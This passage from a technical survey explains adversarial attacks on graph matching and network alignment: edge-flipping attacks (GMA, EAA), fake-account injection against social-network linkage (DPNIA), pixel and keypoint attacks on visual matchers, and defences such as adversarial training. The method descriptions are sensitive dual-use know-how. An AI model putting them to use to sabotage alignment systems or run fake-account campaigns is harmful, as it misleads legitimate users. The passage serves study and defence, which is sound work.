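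The example assumes that each person picks the nearest candidate independently. A one-to-one assignment would still match T correctly after the harmful change, because the correct matches for T and B have a total distance of 2 + 0 = 2, while swapping their partners gives 1 + 3 = 4. Hits@1 and Precision@30 evaluate each node's candidate ranking separately, so they don't reflect this protection unless the scores themselves take the other nodes into account.

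Real networks are sparse, so the densest region probably lies among nodes with few edges. Two nodes with one neighbour each differ in at most two entries, whereas two nodes with 20 neighbours each, none shared, differ in 40. Maximising density should therefore often require deleting edges.

### Choosing which edges to change

For every pair of true partners among the test nodes, GMA tries to maximise

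L = ‖M(v̂ᵢ) − ûₖ‖² + f(v̂ᵢ) + g(ûₖ)

The hats mark the altered rows, and g is the density in the second network. The distance term pushes the two matched nodes apart, while the density terms move each node into a dense region of its own network.

The attack then follows the gradient of L in PGD steps, keeping every entry at 0 or 1, unlike the earlier method, which lets edges take fractional values until the end. According to the paper, a positive derivative adds an edge, a negative one removes it, and a projection limits each node to ε changed edges. The printed formula is less clear because it sets negative gradient values to 0 and then takes the sign, so the result can only be 1 or 0. Two values cannot represent three actions (add, remove, leave alone), so anyone reimplementing the attack would have to decide how to handle the missing case.

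PGD normally starts from the original input. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks starting there often fail to cross the model's decision boundary within a small budget, so they train two small neural networks, one per graph, to propose better starting rows. They split the test pairs into batches and look for parameters θ that adapt well to each batch after a single update. This approach, called meta-learning, avoids a separate search for every pair.

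Training these networks requires the gradient of the final attack loss with respect to θ. The projections in between make that gradient unavailable, so GMA estimates it by trial. It adds random Gaussian noise g₁, …, g_N to the parameters, runs the attack each time, and weights each noise vector by the attack loss a that resulted:

gradient ≈ (1 / Nλ) Σ a(θ + λgᵢ) gᵢ

Suppose λ = 0.1 and a single parameter is tested in two trials, with noise +1 and −1. If the attack losses are 5 and 3 respectively, the estimate is (5 − 3) / 0.2 = 10, so training increases the parameter. The method uses only the attack's result, without differentiating its steps.

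### What the attack did to three matching models

Zhang and colleagues tested GMA on the three pairs of networks described earlier: autonomous systems (AS), Last.fm and LiveJournal (SNS), and DBLP. They attacked DGMC and two embedding methods, SNNA and CrossMNA. SNNA learns a mapping that makes the two networks' distributions of node vectors alike. CrossMNA gives each node one vector for its role within its network and another for its identity across networks. Each attack changed 5% of the edges.

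For comparison, the study tested random changes and five single-graph attacks adapted to use the matching loss. The table shows mismatching rates in per cent, and each row includes only the most damaging of the five adapted attacks.

| Networks | Model | No attack | Random changes | Strongest adapted attack | GMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS | SNNA | 53.9 | 57.5 | 63.1 | 64.2 |
| AS | CrossMNA | 46.6 | 49.9 | 59.1 | 62.9 |
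| AS | DGMC | 34.7 | 37.6 | 49.6 | 54.9 |
| SNS | SNNA | 45.2 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 61.2 |
| SNS | CrossMNA | 50.4 | 52.0 | 64.8 | 69.6 |
| SNS | DGMC | 41.6 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 55.7 |
| DBLP | SNNA | 56.1 | 59.8 | 68.7 | 74.2 |
| DBLP | CrossMNA | 51.9 | 54.0 | 66.6 | 74.3 |
| DBLP | DGMC | 63.2 | 68.8 | 75.4 | 80.7 |

On average, GMA raised the mismatching rate by 17.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the best of the adapted attacks and 3.5 for random changes. Most of the damage seems to come from aiming any competent attack at the matching loss, and GMA's own ideas add about five points. On DBLP, DGMC matched 36.8% of the test nodes correctly before the GMA attack and 19.3% after it, a loss of nearly half its correct matches.

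A small percentage of a large network's edges can also be thousands of edges. If the 5% applies to each network separately, the attack on DBLP changed about 12,100 edges and made DGMC mismatch about 630 more of the 3,600 test pairs. Changing more edges did more harm, and Precision@30 fell quickly once the attacks changed over 10% of edges. Training on more of the known pairs helped, but the damage was still obvious when the models trained on 20% or more of them.

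The gap between GMA and random changes matters for newer alignment methods because their robustness tests often use random changes. *PLANETALIGN*, a benchmark library from 2025, adds and deletes edges at random in one of the two networks. It reports the best results for two methods based on optimal transport, which match all nodes jointly by moving weight from one network to the other at the lowest total cost. One of these is JOENA, introduced in *Joint Optimal Transport and Embedding for Network Alignment* (2025). That paper also found that embedding methods without optimal transport deteriorated much faster under random flips. *Towards Effective and Efficient Graph Alignment without Supervision* (2026) reports that on two of three dataset pairs, its model did better with 50% of edges perturbed than two older methods did on clean data.

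These results are encouraging, but they concern noise, and on the AS networks GMA did about seven times as much damage to DGMC as the same number of random changes. Joint matching might well help against attacks too, as the one-to-one assignment did for T, but confirming this would require testing these methods under attack.

### Which part does the work, and would anyone notice?

Zhang and colleagues compared the full attack with reduced versions. Learned starting points did better than basic PGD in most experiments, and the version built on density alone did better still. They had introduced density mainly to hide the attack, but they explain that nodes are also hard to match when they sit among many similar nodes.

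In a published review of Zhang and colleagues' paper, one reviewer suspected that the attack worked mainly through the distance term in L, not the density term. The distance term already drives true partners apart without a density estimate, so the reviewer asked for a test that separated the two. The paper's comparison of versions did not satisfy the reviewer, who read it as using "density" to label the entire loss. The toy example shows how density can pick out the harmful edges when M is trivial. With a learned M, however, some changes move the mapped row much further than others, so the distance term can also guide the attack.

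The same reviewer asked whether the attack needs the actual matching model or only a substitute, and pointed out that it uses the true pairs. This is a serious limitation because GMA's loss is computed over the test pairs, so the attacker must already know the correspondences the matcher is meant to find. A company that runs both networks might know them, but an outsider usually would not.

One of the two arguments that the changes are imperceptible is that the suggested limit of two to three edges per node is about half the average number of edges per node, even in the sparsest network. The average is the wrong measure because in most social networks a few nodes have very many links and the majority have few. For a node with two edges, a budget of three allows the attacker to delete both and add a new one, which leaves none of the node's original edges for a matcher to use.

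The other argument is that a node in a dense region does not stand out. This is plausible if the defender looks for unusual nodes in a single snapshot, but a defender with an earlier copy of the network would see the changed edges wherever the node ended up. The reviewer objected that the budget alone determines whether a change is noticeable, and that changing one of a node's two edges is obvious whatever the density. Another reviewer asked for evidence that the changes go unnoticed. The paper's main experiments measure matching errors, not detection, so the evidence that the attack works is much stronger than the evidence that it goes unnoticed. The conference accepted Zhang and colleagues' paper and encouraged them to address the remaining concerns.

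### Attacking the alignment of knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Entity alignment matches entries that refer to the same thing in two such graphs, which are often in different languages. In *Adversarial Attack against Cross-lingual Knowledge Graph Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied the density idea to this task in an attack called EAA. Several of them had also worked on GMA.

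EAA keeps the density terms, drops the learned starting points, and addresses vanishing gradients. The models it attacks score a pair of entities by the inner product s of their vectors, and the training loss for a true pair is −log σ(s), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The gradient of this loss with respect to s has magnitude 1 − σ(s), which is nearly zero when the model is confident (about 0.000045 at s = 10).

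EAA therefore multiplies all the vectors by a factor α while it computes gradients. This multiplies every score by α², so the ranking of candidates stays the same. With α = 0.5, the score of 10 becomes 2.5 and the slope rises to 0.076. Even after the chain rule multiplies it by α², the gradient is about 400 times as large as before. The method chooses α so that the slope stays above a threshold and the gradient neither shrinks nor grows much on its way back through the network to the edges. Raising the temperature of a Sinkhorn layer has a similar effect.

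Like FGSM, EAA uses only the sign of the gradient. Amplification can therefore help only where the gradient would otherwise round to zero, or where the density terms or other pairs would outweigh the alignment term. EAA still improved on basic PGD in most tests.

The experiments used DBP15K, three pairs of graphs that link Chinese, Japanese and French entries to English ones. Each graph has roughly 66,000 to 106,000 entities, and each pair has 15,000 known matches, 30% of which were used for training. Changing 5% of relations with EAA reduced Hits@1 by an average of 24.5 percentage points across three alignment models, compared with 17.6 for the best competing attack in each case. The largest drop was on the Chinese–English data, where Hits@1 for the model RNM fell from 84.1% to 52.5%.

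REA, a model built to withstand noise, also fell on those data, from 79.2% to 53.8%. However, REA is designed to detect false links among the known matches, while EAA leaves those matches unchanged and alters relations inside each graph.

The comparison has no random baseline, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from careful targeting. At least one clean result also looks like an error. For one model on French–English, the mean reciprocal rank is 0.910 and Hits@1 is 0.919, but the mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the true match's rank, so it can never be lower than Hits@1.

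The EAA paper also recommends changing two to three relations per entity, on the grounds that this is below the average of 2.3 to 2.9, although three is above it. As in the GMA paper, the average appears to count each link only once, and the true figures are about twice as high, at 4.6 to 5.7. *Adversarial Attack Detection and Defense in Graph Alignment and Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, 2025), a dissertation by a member of both teams, presents EAA again, along with a defence that tries to undo such changes before alignment.

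### Fake accounts instead of edited friendships

In GMA and EAA, the attacker can edit any edge. On a social network, only the two account holders can create or end a friendship, so an attacker would have to persuade many users or hack their accounts. *A Low-cost, High-impact Node Injection Approach for Attacking Social Network Alignment* (Jiang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) presents DPNIA, which instead creates fake accounts and sends friend requests from them, leaving every existing friendship in place.

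Many alignment methods count shared friends whose accounts on both networks are already known. If Ana has an account on network 1, the method looks for the account on network 2 with the most links to the known counterparts of her friends. An attacker can outrank the real candidates by creating a fake account on network 2 with more of these links. Suppose six of Ana's friends have known counterparts, and the best real candidate is linked to four of those counterparts. A fake account linked to five ranks first. If the best real candidate is linked to all six, the fake account can only tie.

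Unlike GMA, DPNIA does not require the true test pairs. The attacker does not need to know Ana's real second account, because the fake one outscores every other candidate. The attacker must still know which pairs the alignment method starts from, and in the experiments these were 90% of all true pairs.

DPNIA looks for users whose friends overlap, because handling every user separately would be inefficient. If the same five links make the aligner mismatch Ana and three other people, one fake account is enough for all four. The search builds each group one user at a time, keeps only the friends that the whole group shares, and stops when too few remain for the fake account to outscore the real candidates. It stores intermediate results to avoid repeating work, a technique called dynamic programming. It starts with the easiest targets, which are users whose best candidate shares few friends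 with them and users with many known friends whom that candidate does not share.

Jiang and colleagues tested five alignment methods on four pairs of social networks. They injected 200 fake accounts, with an average of 200 links each, into each network, and also tried fake accounts with random links. The table shows Precision@30, in per cent, for three of the methods on the two Foursquare–Twitter pairs. SOIDP and FRUI count shared friends, while IONE compares embeddings.

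| Pair | Method | No attack | Random fake accounts | DPNIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | SOIDP | 84.2 | 65.9 | 15.5 |
| Smaller | FRUI | 85.0 | 68.8 | 26.4 |
| Smaller | IONE | 86.5 | 98.2 | 77.5 |
| Larger | SOIDP | 71.7 | 65.9 | 44.1 |
| Larger | FRUI | 67.8 | 65.0 | 42.5 |
| Larger | IONE | 65.8 | 65.4 | 60.5 |

The drop for SOIDP on the smaller pair is very large, but so is the attack's budget. The attack adds 200 accounts with 200 links each, or about 40,000 new links, to each network. The networks in that pair have 1,507 accounts each and only 18,470 and 13,843 real links, so most of the links in the attacked networks are fake. On the larger pair, the fake links amount to 52% of the real ones on Foursquare and 24% on Twitter, and the damage is much smaller. The description "low-cost" is hard to defend for a budget so far above GMA's 5%. A later version of the paper has the more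 modest title *An Effective Node Injection Approach for Attacking Social Network Alignment*.

DPNIA had little effect on IONE, although Jiang and colleagues had argued that it should work on embeddings. They reasoned that sharing more known friends lowers the largest possible distance between two nodes' vectors. But the actual distance can be anything up to that maximum, so the fake account may still end up further away than the real one.

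Adding random fake accounts even helped IONE on three of the four pairs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra links gave users with few friends better vectors, which made those users easier to match.

### Is the attacker protecting people?

Jiang and colleagues regard the alignment tool as the threat. Software for linking accounts is freely available, and someone could use it to combine a person's employer on one site with their home address and daily commute on another, then use the result for a scam. They see breaking the alignment as a way to protect people who never agreed to have their accounts linked. The GMA paper also describes linking accounts as a privacy risk. The reviewer who objected to its use of true pairs suggested a version without them, so that a social network could use the attack to anonymise its data.

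The opposing view is that alignment has many legitimate uses, such as verifying identities, making recommendations, translating between knowledge bases and comparing protein networks. The GMA paper warns that malicious people can insert false information into graphs built by the public. On this view, a successful attack is sabotage and a robust aligner is the goal. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so any defence that makes alignment more reliable for biologists may also help stalkers.

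The two purposes require different attackers, though. *Adversarial for Social Privacy* (2022) objects that GMA changes both networks, while someone trying to protect users rarely has authority over more than one. DPNIA's results suggest that an attack is much weaker when it is limited to one network. On a pair of networks built from friendships and retweets, average Precision@30 over the five methods was 45.1% when 200 fake accounts were added to each network and 65.2% when all 400 were added to one.

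A protector also needs a stricter measure of success than a saboteur, who only has to lower average accuracy, because a person who wants to stay unlinked gains nothing from other people's mismatches. After DPNIA's attack on the larger Foursquare–Twitter pair, SOIDP still ranked the true account among its top 30 candidates for 44.1% of test users. Someone determined to identify a user could check 30 profiles by hand, using names and photographs that the attack doesn't change.

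The fake accounts have drawbacks. People have to accept friend requests from strangers, which may expose their profiles to whoever runs the accounts, and the platform may delete the accounts once it notices them. The protector also doesn't know which alignment method the snoop will use. If it is an embedding method like IONE, badly placed fake accounts could make users easier to identify. On the smaller pair, random fake accounts raised the share of users whose true account was among the top 30 from 86.5% to 98.2%.

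## How do small changes to an image or its keypoints break visual graph matching?

A visual matcher builds its graph from keypoints marked on a photograph, rather than starting with existing edges like those in a social network. An attacker can therefore change the graph without editing any edge directly. In *Appearance and Structure Aware Robust Deep Visual Graph Matching*, the main study of such attacks, Ren and colleagues attacked three matching networks.

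The pixel attack changes each brightness value by up to 8/255 and leaves the keypoints where they are. The locality attack leaves the image unchanged, moves the keypoints and rebuilds the graph from the new positions. A combined attack changes both the pixels and the keypoints.

The 8-pixel limit on keypoint movements applies along each axis, so a diagonal move can cover up to 11.3 pixels. That is a modest error by the standards of semantic correspondence, a related task in which a program has to find each keypoint in the second image instead of choosing among marked ones. In tests of this task, an answer typically counts as correct if its distance from the true keypoint is within 10% of the length of the longer side of the box around the object, as Chong explains in *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025). If the object fills a 256-pixel image, this allows an error of up to 25.6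 pixels.

The locality attack assumes that the attacker controls the keypoint coordinates. An attacker who can only alter the photograph can't move points that a human annotator marks, but might mislead a program that places them automatically. The attack is also a worst-case test of ordinary imprecision in keypoint placement, since two annotators rarely click on exactly the same spot.

### What happens when a keypoint moves

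Moving a keypoint changes the features that the network reads there. In PCA-GM, Yan and colleagues interpolate these features from two VGG16 layers whose grid points lie 8 and 16 pixels apart in the image. Take two neighbouring points on the finer grid with feature vectors F₀ and F₁. Along the line between them, a keypoint x pixels past the first one gets the vector

h = (1 − x/8) · F₀ + (x/8) · F₁

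At x = 0 the vector h is F₀, and moving the keypoint 8 pixels replaces it entirely with F₁. The photograph is the same, but the vector may now describe the sky beside the wing tip. The derivative of h with respect to x is (F₁ − F₀)/8, so a small move changes h most where neighbouring grid points have very different features, as they may along an object's outline. A white-box attacker can compute this derivative and choose the most harmful direction for every keypoint.

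Moving a keypoint can also change the graph's edges. If four keypoints form a quadrilateral with no other keypoints nearby, Delaunay triangulation draws its four sides and one of its two diagonals. The point where the diagonals cross splits each into two parts, and the triangulation keeps the diagonal whose two parts have the smaller product of lengths.

Suppose that, in an image of an aeroplane from above, the line between the wing tips crosses the line from nose to tail. Each wing tip is 40 pixels from the crossing point, and the nose and tail are each 42 pixels from it. Multiplying the two distances in each pair gives 40 · 40 = 1,600 for the wing tips and 42 · 42 = 1,764 for the nose and tail. The edge joins the pair with the smaller product, which here is the wing tips. If an attacker moves the nose 8 pixels towards the tail, the second product falls to 34 · 42 = 1,428, and the edge between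 the wing tips is replaced by one between the nose and tail.

Only the nose moved, but all four keypoints now have different neighbours. Each wing tip went from three neighbours to two, and the nose and tail each went from two to three. PCA-GM averages the vectors of a node's neighbours, so all four averages change, and the next layer passes the change on to any keypoints connected to these four.

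### How far accuracy falls

Without an attack, NGMv2 matched 80.4% of keypoints correctly on Pascal VOC. *GMTR* (2023), a paper on a newer matcher, reports 80.1% for the same network, so the baseline is normal. A single FGSM step lowered accuracy to 37.0% with the pixel attack, 64.5% with the locality attack and 33.5% with both.

The pixel attack unsurprisingly did more damage, since a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 brightness values to change, while nine keypoints have only 18 coordinates. For so few numbers, the locality attack's loss of 16 percentage points is considerable. Adding it to the pixel attack increased the damage by only 3.5 points, presumably because many of the keypoints it would have affected were already mismatched.

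Ren and colleagues also ran stronger attacks and included CIE, a network that extends PCA-GM by learning vectors for edges as well as nodes. The table shows the accuracy remaining after these attacks, in per cent.

| White-box attack | PCA-GM | CIE | NGMv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel PGD, 20 steps | 9.8 | 9.8 | 24.4 |
| Pixel PGD, 50 steps | 8.8 | 9.2 | 23.9 |
| Combined PGD, 50 steps | 8.0 | 8.2 | 21.5 |
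| Targeted C&W, 20 steps | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Some of these scores are no better than guessing. A random one-to-one matching of n keypoints gets one right on average, because each keypoint has a 1/n chance of being matched to its true partner. With nine keypoints, that is an accuracy of 11%. An attack that only erased all useful information would leave accuracy at about this level. The C&W attack pushed all three networks well below it, so it must have steered keypoints towards wrong partners.

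The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, usually tries to raise a wrong answer's score above the right one's. Its targeted version does this for a particular wrong answer. Going from 20 to 50 PGD steps lowered NGMv2's accuracy by less than half a point, but switching to C&W lowered it by another 22 points with only 20 steps. The small effect of extra PGD steps therefore didn't show that PGD was close to the strongest possible attack. NGMv2 appeared more than twice as robust as the other two networks under PGD but was the least robust of the three under C&W.

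The loss function may explain the gap. If PGD maximises the cross-entropy used in training, a keypoint whose true partner has probability p influences the direction of each step roughly in proportion to 1 − p. A keypoint that is already mismatched, with p = 0.01, therefore has about 990 times as much influence as one correctly matched with p = 0.999. PGD then uses its budget to make the wrong match even more wrong while the confident correct match survives, and more steps don't fix this. An attack on score gaps can stop pushing a keypoint once it is mismatched and move on to the others. This explanation fits the numbers, but confirming it would require running PGD on NGMv2 with only the loss changed.

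Ren and colleagues' supplement gives a second accuracy for PCA-GM under 20 steps of pixel PGD, 14.0% instead of 9.8%. It comes from a separate comparison in which PCA-GM scored 64.8% without an attack, 31.5% under 20 steps of the locality attack, which moves only the keypoints, and 12.6% under the combined attack. The supplement doesn't explain the discrepancy, which could come from separately trained copies of the network or different starting points for the attack. A difference of about four points between the study's tables may therefore mean little, but moving the keypoints alone halved PCA-GM's accuracy, and that drop is far too large to dismiss in this way.

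The supplement also shows one randomly chosen image pair for each of ten classes. In the sheep pair, NGMv2 matched all nine keypoints correctly before the attacks, one after the pixel attack and none after the combined attack. The attacks had less effect on the dog pair, where correct matches fell from nine of nine to five and then four. Across all ten pairs, correct matches fell from more than 70 of 79 to 27 and then 13. Random one-to-one matchings would have got about ten right.

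### Are edge scores the weak point?

NGMv2's affinity matrix combines two sets of scores, with node scores on the diagonal and edge scores in the other entries.

Ren and colleagues tested which set is more vulnerable by computing one from the attacked input and the other from the clean input, then running the network's keypoint matching on both together. No real attacker could combine the sets this way. The attack was a single FGSM step, and clean accuracy was again 80.4%.

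| Scores computed from the attacked input | Pixel attack | Locality attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node scores only | 56.1 | 70.9 | 55.4 |
| Edge scores only | 40.4 | 69.5 | 37.4 |
| Both | 37.0 | 64.5 | 33.5 |

Under the pixel attack, corrupting only the node scores reduced performance by 24 points, corrupting only the edge scores reduced it by 40, and corrupting both reduced it by 43. Ren and colleagues conclude that the learned edge scores are more vulnerable than the node scores, "probably" because attacks on them affect the graph neural network more.

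NGMv2's architecture makes this plausible. Its association graph uses the edge scores as link weights, so they control how much information each vertex receives from every other vertex in each layer. A wrong node score, by contrast, initially affects only one vertex.

But the test measures only the final accuracy, so it can't show whether the graph network amplifies errors in edge scores or whether those scores were further off to begin with. There is good reason to suspect the second, because an edge score depends on four keypoints and a node score on two, which gives an attack more inputs to corrupt. There are also more edge scores. Nine keypoints in each image give 81 node scores, while Delaunay triangulation can give each image up to 21 edges, so there can be up to 441 edge scores.

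The direction of the attack matters too. If FGSM followed the gradient of the whole network, and most of that gradient came through the edge scores, the attack was barely aimed at the node scores. An attack aimed at the node scores alone might leave much less than 56.1%. Attacking each set of scores with its own gradient, and measuring how far the scores moved, would separate these possibilities.

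Under the locality attack, the difference between corrupted node scores and corrupted edge scores was only 1.4 points. This also counts against the idea that the graph network magnifies any error in edge scores. If it did, the difference should have been clear here as well, unless the attack changed the edge scores very little.

In an earlier experiment, Rolínek and colleagues set all edge costs to zero in BB-GM, which shares its image processing with NGMv2, and accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different solvers, but it suggests that wrong edge scores do far more harm than missing ones, and that a matcher under attack might do better to ignore its edge scores altogether. The published attacks on NGMv2 did not include this check.

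### Attacks without access to the network

All the attacks above used the target network's own gradients. For a black-box test, Ren and colleagues created altered images with NGMv2 and ran PCA-GM and CIE on them. They used MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to iterated FGSM. Each step follows a running total of past gradients, so the image changes mostly in directions that stay harmful over several steps. These directions are less likely to depend on quirks of one network.

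Accuracy fell to 35.9% for PCA-GM and 27.3% for CIE. Measured against the clean figure of 64.8%, PCA-GM's accuracy fell by about 29 points, more than half of what it lost to white-box PGD. An attacker can therefore reduce accuracy substantially without querying the target.

However, all three networks extract image features with VGG16, according to Wang and colleagues. A change that distorts these features will probably cause errors in any matcher that uses them, whichever solver follows. The experiment is realistic for an attacker who knows or guesses the image network, but the attack could transfer much less well to a matcher with a different one.

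### Related attacks since 2022

Later studies have mostly attacked related systems that match points between images without solving a graph matching problem. One example is simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), where a robot works out its own path by following points from one camera frame to the next. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) attacks GCNv2, a neural network that detects and describes these points, with methods based on FGSM and PGD, and measures the effect on the robot's estimated path. Limiting the changes to objects in the scene gave similar results to altering the whole frame.

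*Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026) attacks systems that work out where a photograph was taken. These systems compress image features by product quantisation, which splits each vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest entry in a fixed list. Picking the nearest entry, like choosing a permutation, is a discrete step with no useful derivative. The paper also describes a 2022 attack on point matching in SLAM that exploits perceptual aliasing, where different places look alike. GMA exploited the same weakness in social networks by moving a node among many similar ones.

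Graph matchers may have an advantage over these systems because they compare whole arrangements of points and usually enforce a one-to-one matching. But the results of Ren and colleagues suggest that these features give little protection by themselves, since NGMv2 has both and still fell to 2.3%.

Other recent work tests natural damage instead of attacks. Chong applied 14 kinds of damage, including rotation, motion blur, JPEG compression and fog, to one image in each of 1,464 pairs. A combination of two large image models, Stable Diffusion and DINO, found 73.3% of keypoints in the clean pairs, 66.5% after digital damage such as compression, and 51.1% after geometric changes such as rotation.

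In these results, small errors in pixel values did little harm and geometric changes did much more. The order was reversed for NGMv2, where adversarially chosen pixel changes lowered the score by 43 points and adversarially chosen keypoint movements lowered it by 16. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they involve different tasks and rotating a photograph changes it far more than shifting its keypoints by 8 pixels. But a matcher's good score on compressed or noisy images is very little evidence of how well it would withstand an attack.

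Matchers have also become more accurate since Ren and colleagues' study. *GMTR* builds its solver from transformers, networks that use attention to weigh every part of their input against every other, and reaches 83.6% accuracy on Pascal VOC. Adding its image module to older networks raises NGMv2 from 80.1% to 83.3% and BB-GM from 79.0% to 84.5%. Nobody appears to have published results for the pixel and locality attacks on these newer versions, so whether they are harder to fool is unknown.

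## Which training methods protect visual graph matching?

The best-documented defence for visual matchers is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples generated during training. Other papers use "robust" to mean resistant to random errors, such as noisy features or carelessly marked keypoints. Their methods can improve accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their tests give little evidence of how well the matchers would withstand an attack.

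### Robust to random errors

ThinkLab's *Think Match*, a collection of matching software and benchmarks, lists *Combinatorial Learning of Robust Deep Graph Matching* (2020) as the journal version of PCA-GM. It keeps PCA-GM's embedding approach and cross-entropy loss. The paper claims robustness to noise and to outliers, which are keypoints with no partner in the other image. But the loss measures errors only on the original training images, not on versions an attacker could make. PCA-GM, trained with the same loss, fell below 10% accuracy under the pixel attack.

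Robustness to one kind of random error doesn't guarantee robustness to another. *Ensemble Quadratic Assignment Network for Graph Matching* (2024) compared three methods on sets of points in the plane. The classical algorithm FGM was stable when the features became noisier but deteriorated badly when outliers appeared. DGMC coped with outliers but was very sensitive to feature noise. In earlier tests, DGMC had recovered every node after random edge deletions, so whether it counts as robust depends on the type of error tested. The paper's own network, which builds 160 approximate QAP solvers into its layers, lost a little accuracy to noise and coped well with outliers.

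An attacker can also do far more harm than random noise of the same size, because random changes to many inputs mostly cancel while chosen ones add up. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights are equal in size, chosen changes typically move it about √n times as far as random ones. √n is about 443 for the pixel values of a 256 × 256 colour photograph, but only about 4 for the coordinates of nine keypoints.

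These figures are rough because real networks are not linear, but they suggest that random keypoint shifts are a less misleading substitute for an attack than random pixel noise is.

### Learning from misplaced keypoints

Some keypoints in the training data are in the wrong place. For example, an annotator may have to guess the position of a chair leg hidden behind a table. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Matching with Bi-level Noisy Correspondence*, point out that one such mistake teaches the network to match the wrong nodes and, because edges join nodes, the wrong edges too.

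COMMON trains node vectors so that each keypoint's vector is more similar to its annotated partner's than to any other candidate's. Two further loss terms compare edges. One of them pushes the similarity between two keypoints in the first image to match the similarity between their partners in the second.

COMMON handles wrong annotations by using a second copy of the network as a teacher. After each training step, the teacher's parameters become 99.5% of their old values plus 0.5% of the main network's, so the teacher is roughly an average of the main network over the last few hundred steps. Neural networks tend to learn simple, common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so the teacher should reflect the correct annotations more than the wrong ones.

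The main network then trains on targets that weight the annotation at 60% and the teacher's prediction at 40%. Suppose the annotation wrongly pairs a left ear with a right ear, while the teacher gives that pair a probability of 0.1 and the correct pair 0.9. The target is then 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.64 for the wrong pair and 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.36 for the correct one, so the teacher reduces the effect of the mistake, but the wrong pair still has the higher target. The loss also gives less weight to edges between keypoints with low teacher confidence. If the teacher's confidence in two keypoints is 0.9 and 0.4, the loss multiplies the disagreement on their edge by √(0.9 · 0.4) = 0.6 before squaring it.

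Lin and colleagues tested this on Willow by moving between 0% and 50% of the training keypoints in random directions, each by 10% to 20% of the size of the box around the object. In a box that fills a 256-pixel image, that is 26 to 51 pixels, or more than three times the locality attack's limit along each axis. COMMON did better than the other methods at every noise level, and the teacher helped throughout. After training with 30% of keypoints moved, the network gave intact pairs an average similarity of 0.95 and damaged pairs 0.6, although it could hardly distinguish the two before training.

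On Pascal VOC without added noise, COMMON reached 82.7% and NGMv2 reached 80.1%. Removing COMMON's teacher, which handles wrong annotations, lowered its result to 81.8%, so the teacher accounts for only about a third of the lead. The rest comes from other parts of the design, including the contrastive loss, which reached 81.3% alone.

*Cross-graph meta matching correction for noisy graph matching* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the teacher with a small correcting network. This network examines the whole graph's features and geometric consistency, gives every node and edge a confidence score, and reduces the influence of doubtful assignments. The two networks train together, and Li and colleagues report improvements on three benchmarks. According to ThinkLab, a 2026 follow-up to COMMON that also handles keypoints with no partner reached 83.1% on Pascal VOC and 99.3% on Willow.

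These methods address a different problem from the attacks on visual matchers. COMMON is tested with noise in the training annotations, whereas the pixel and locality attacks change the inputs to a trained network. Lin and colleagues describe their problem as remarkably different from adversarial attack.

These results also don't show that COMMON can resist an attacker who poisons the annotations, because it relies on mistakes being irregular. Suppose an attacker swaps the left and right ear labels in every training photograph of a cat with a collar. The network could learn the swap as a simple pattern, and the teacher would learn it too, because it is an average of the network. The blend would then reinforce the error instead of correcting it.

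Running the existing attacks on COMMON would help show whether dropping edge scores makes a matcher safer or merely leads the attacker to concentrate on node scores. Like NGMv2, COMMON reads image features from VGG16 and processes them with SplineConv, so it probably shares weaknesses in those parts. Corrupted edge scores caused most of the damage in the attacks on NGMv2, but COMMON uses none at test time, when it runs the Hungarian algorithm on node scores alone.

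### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, turns learning into a contest. For each example, an attack searches the set S of permitted changes for the one that raises the loss most, and the training step then lowers the loss on that changed example:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

In practice, FGSM or a few steps of PGD replace the exact maximum. For a matcher, δ can change pixels, keypoint positions or both.

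*Appearance and Structure Aware Robust Deep Visual Graph Matching* trains on shifted keypoints as well as changed pixels in a defence called ASAR-GM. It also adds a penalty, the appearance-aware regulariser, to the loss:

training loss = matching loss on attacked examples + β · R

R is the regulariser, and β = 1.5 for every training example. R acts on keypoints that look alike across the two images and so are easy to confuse, such as the left ear in one image and the right ear in the other.

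These pairs deserve attention because small changes in their scores can swap them. Suppose each ear scores 5.0 with its true partner and 4.8 with the other ear. The correct matching beats the swap by only 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. An attacker who can shift all four scores by 0.2 can change this gap by 0.8, so the swap wins. If training lowers the wrong scores to 4.0, the gap grows to 2.0 and the same attack fails. Training to separate an ear from a tail would achieve much less, because if those wrong scores are already 1.0, the gap is 8.0.

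A network trained only with a penalty on the gap could lower that penalty by enlarging all its scores. This would not make the network more robust, because the attacker's shifts would grow too. Training on attacked examples discourages this, because the network would still return the wrong matching on those examples and the larger scores would usually increase the loss.

The defence adds little computation to training. Two of the three configurations that Ren and colleagues describe (1 and 2) create attacked examples with a single FGSM step. They need one extra backward pass per batch, which serves both the attack and the regulariser, whereas adversarial training with ten PGD steps would need ten. Configuration 3 uses two PGD steps for better robustness, so the figure of one extra pass does not apply to it.

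### How much accuracy survives an attack

In their main test, Ren and colleagues compared an undefended NGMv2 with two defended versions, one trained on attacked pixels only and the other with ASAR-GM. The table shows accuracy on Pascal VOC, in per cent. For the last row, they made the altered images using the undefended network and tested the defended networks on them.

| Attack | No defence | Pixel training | ASAR-GM |
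|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel PGD, 50 steps | 23.9 | 70.5 | 70.6 |
| Combined PGD, 50 steps | 21.5 | 54.1 | 69.6 |
| Targeted C&W, 20 steps | 2.3 | 70.7 | 70.8 |
| Transferred MI-FGSM | – | 71.3 | 73.2 |

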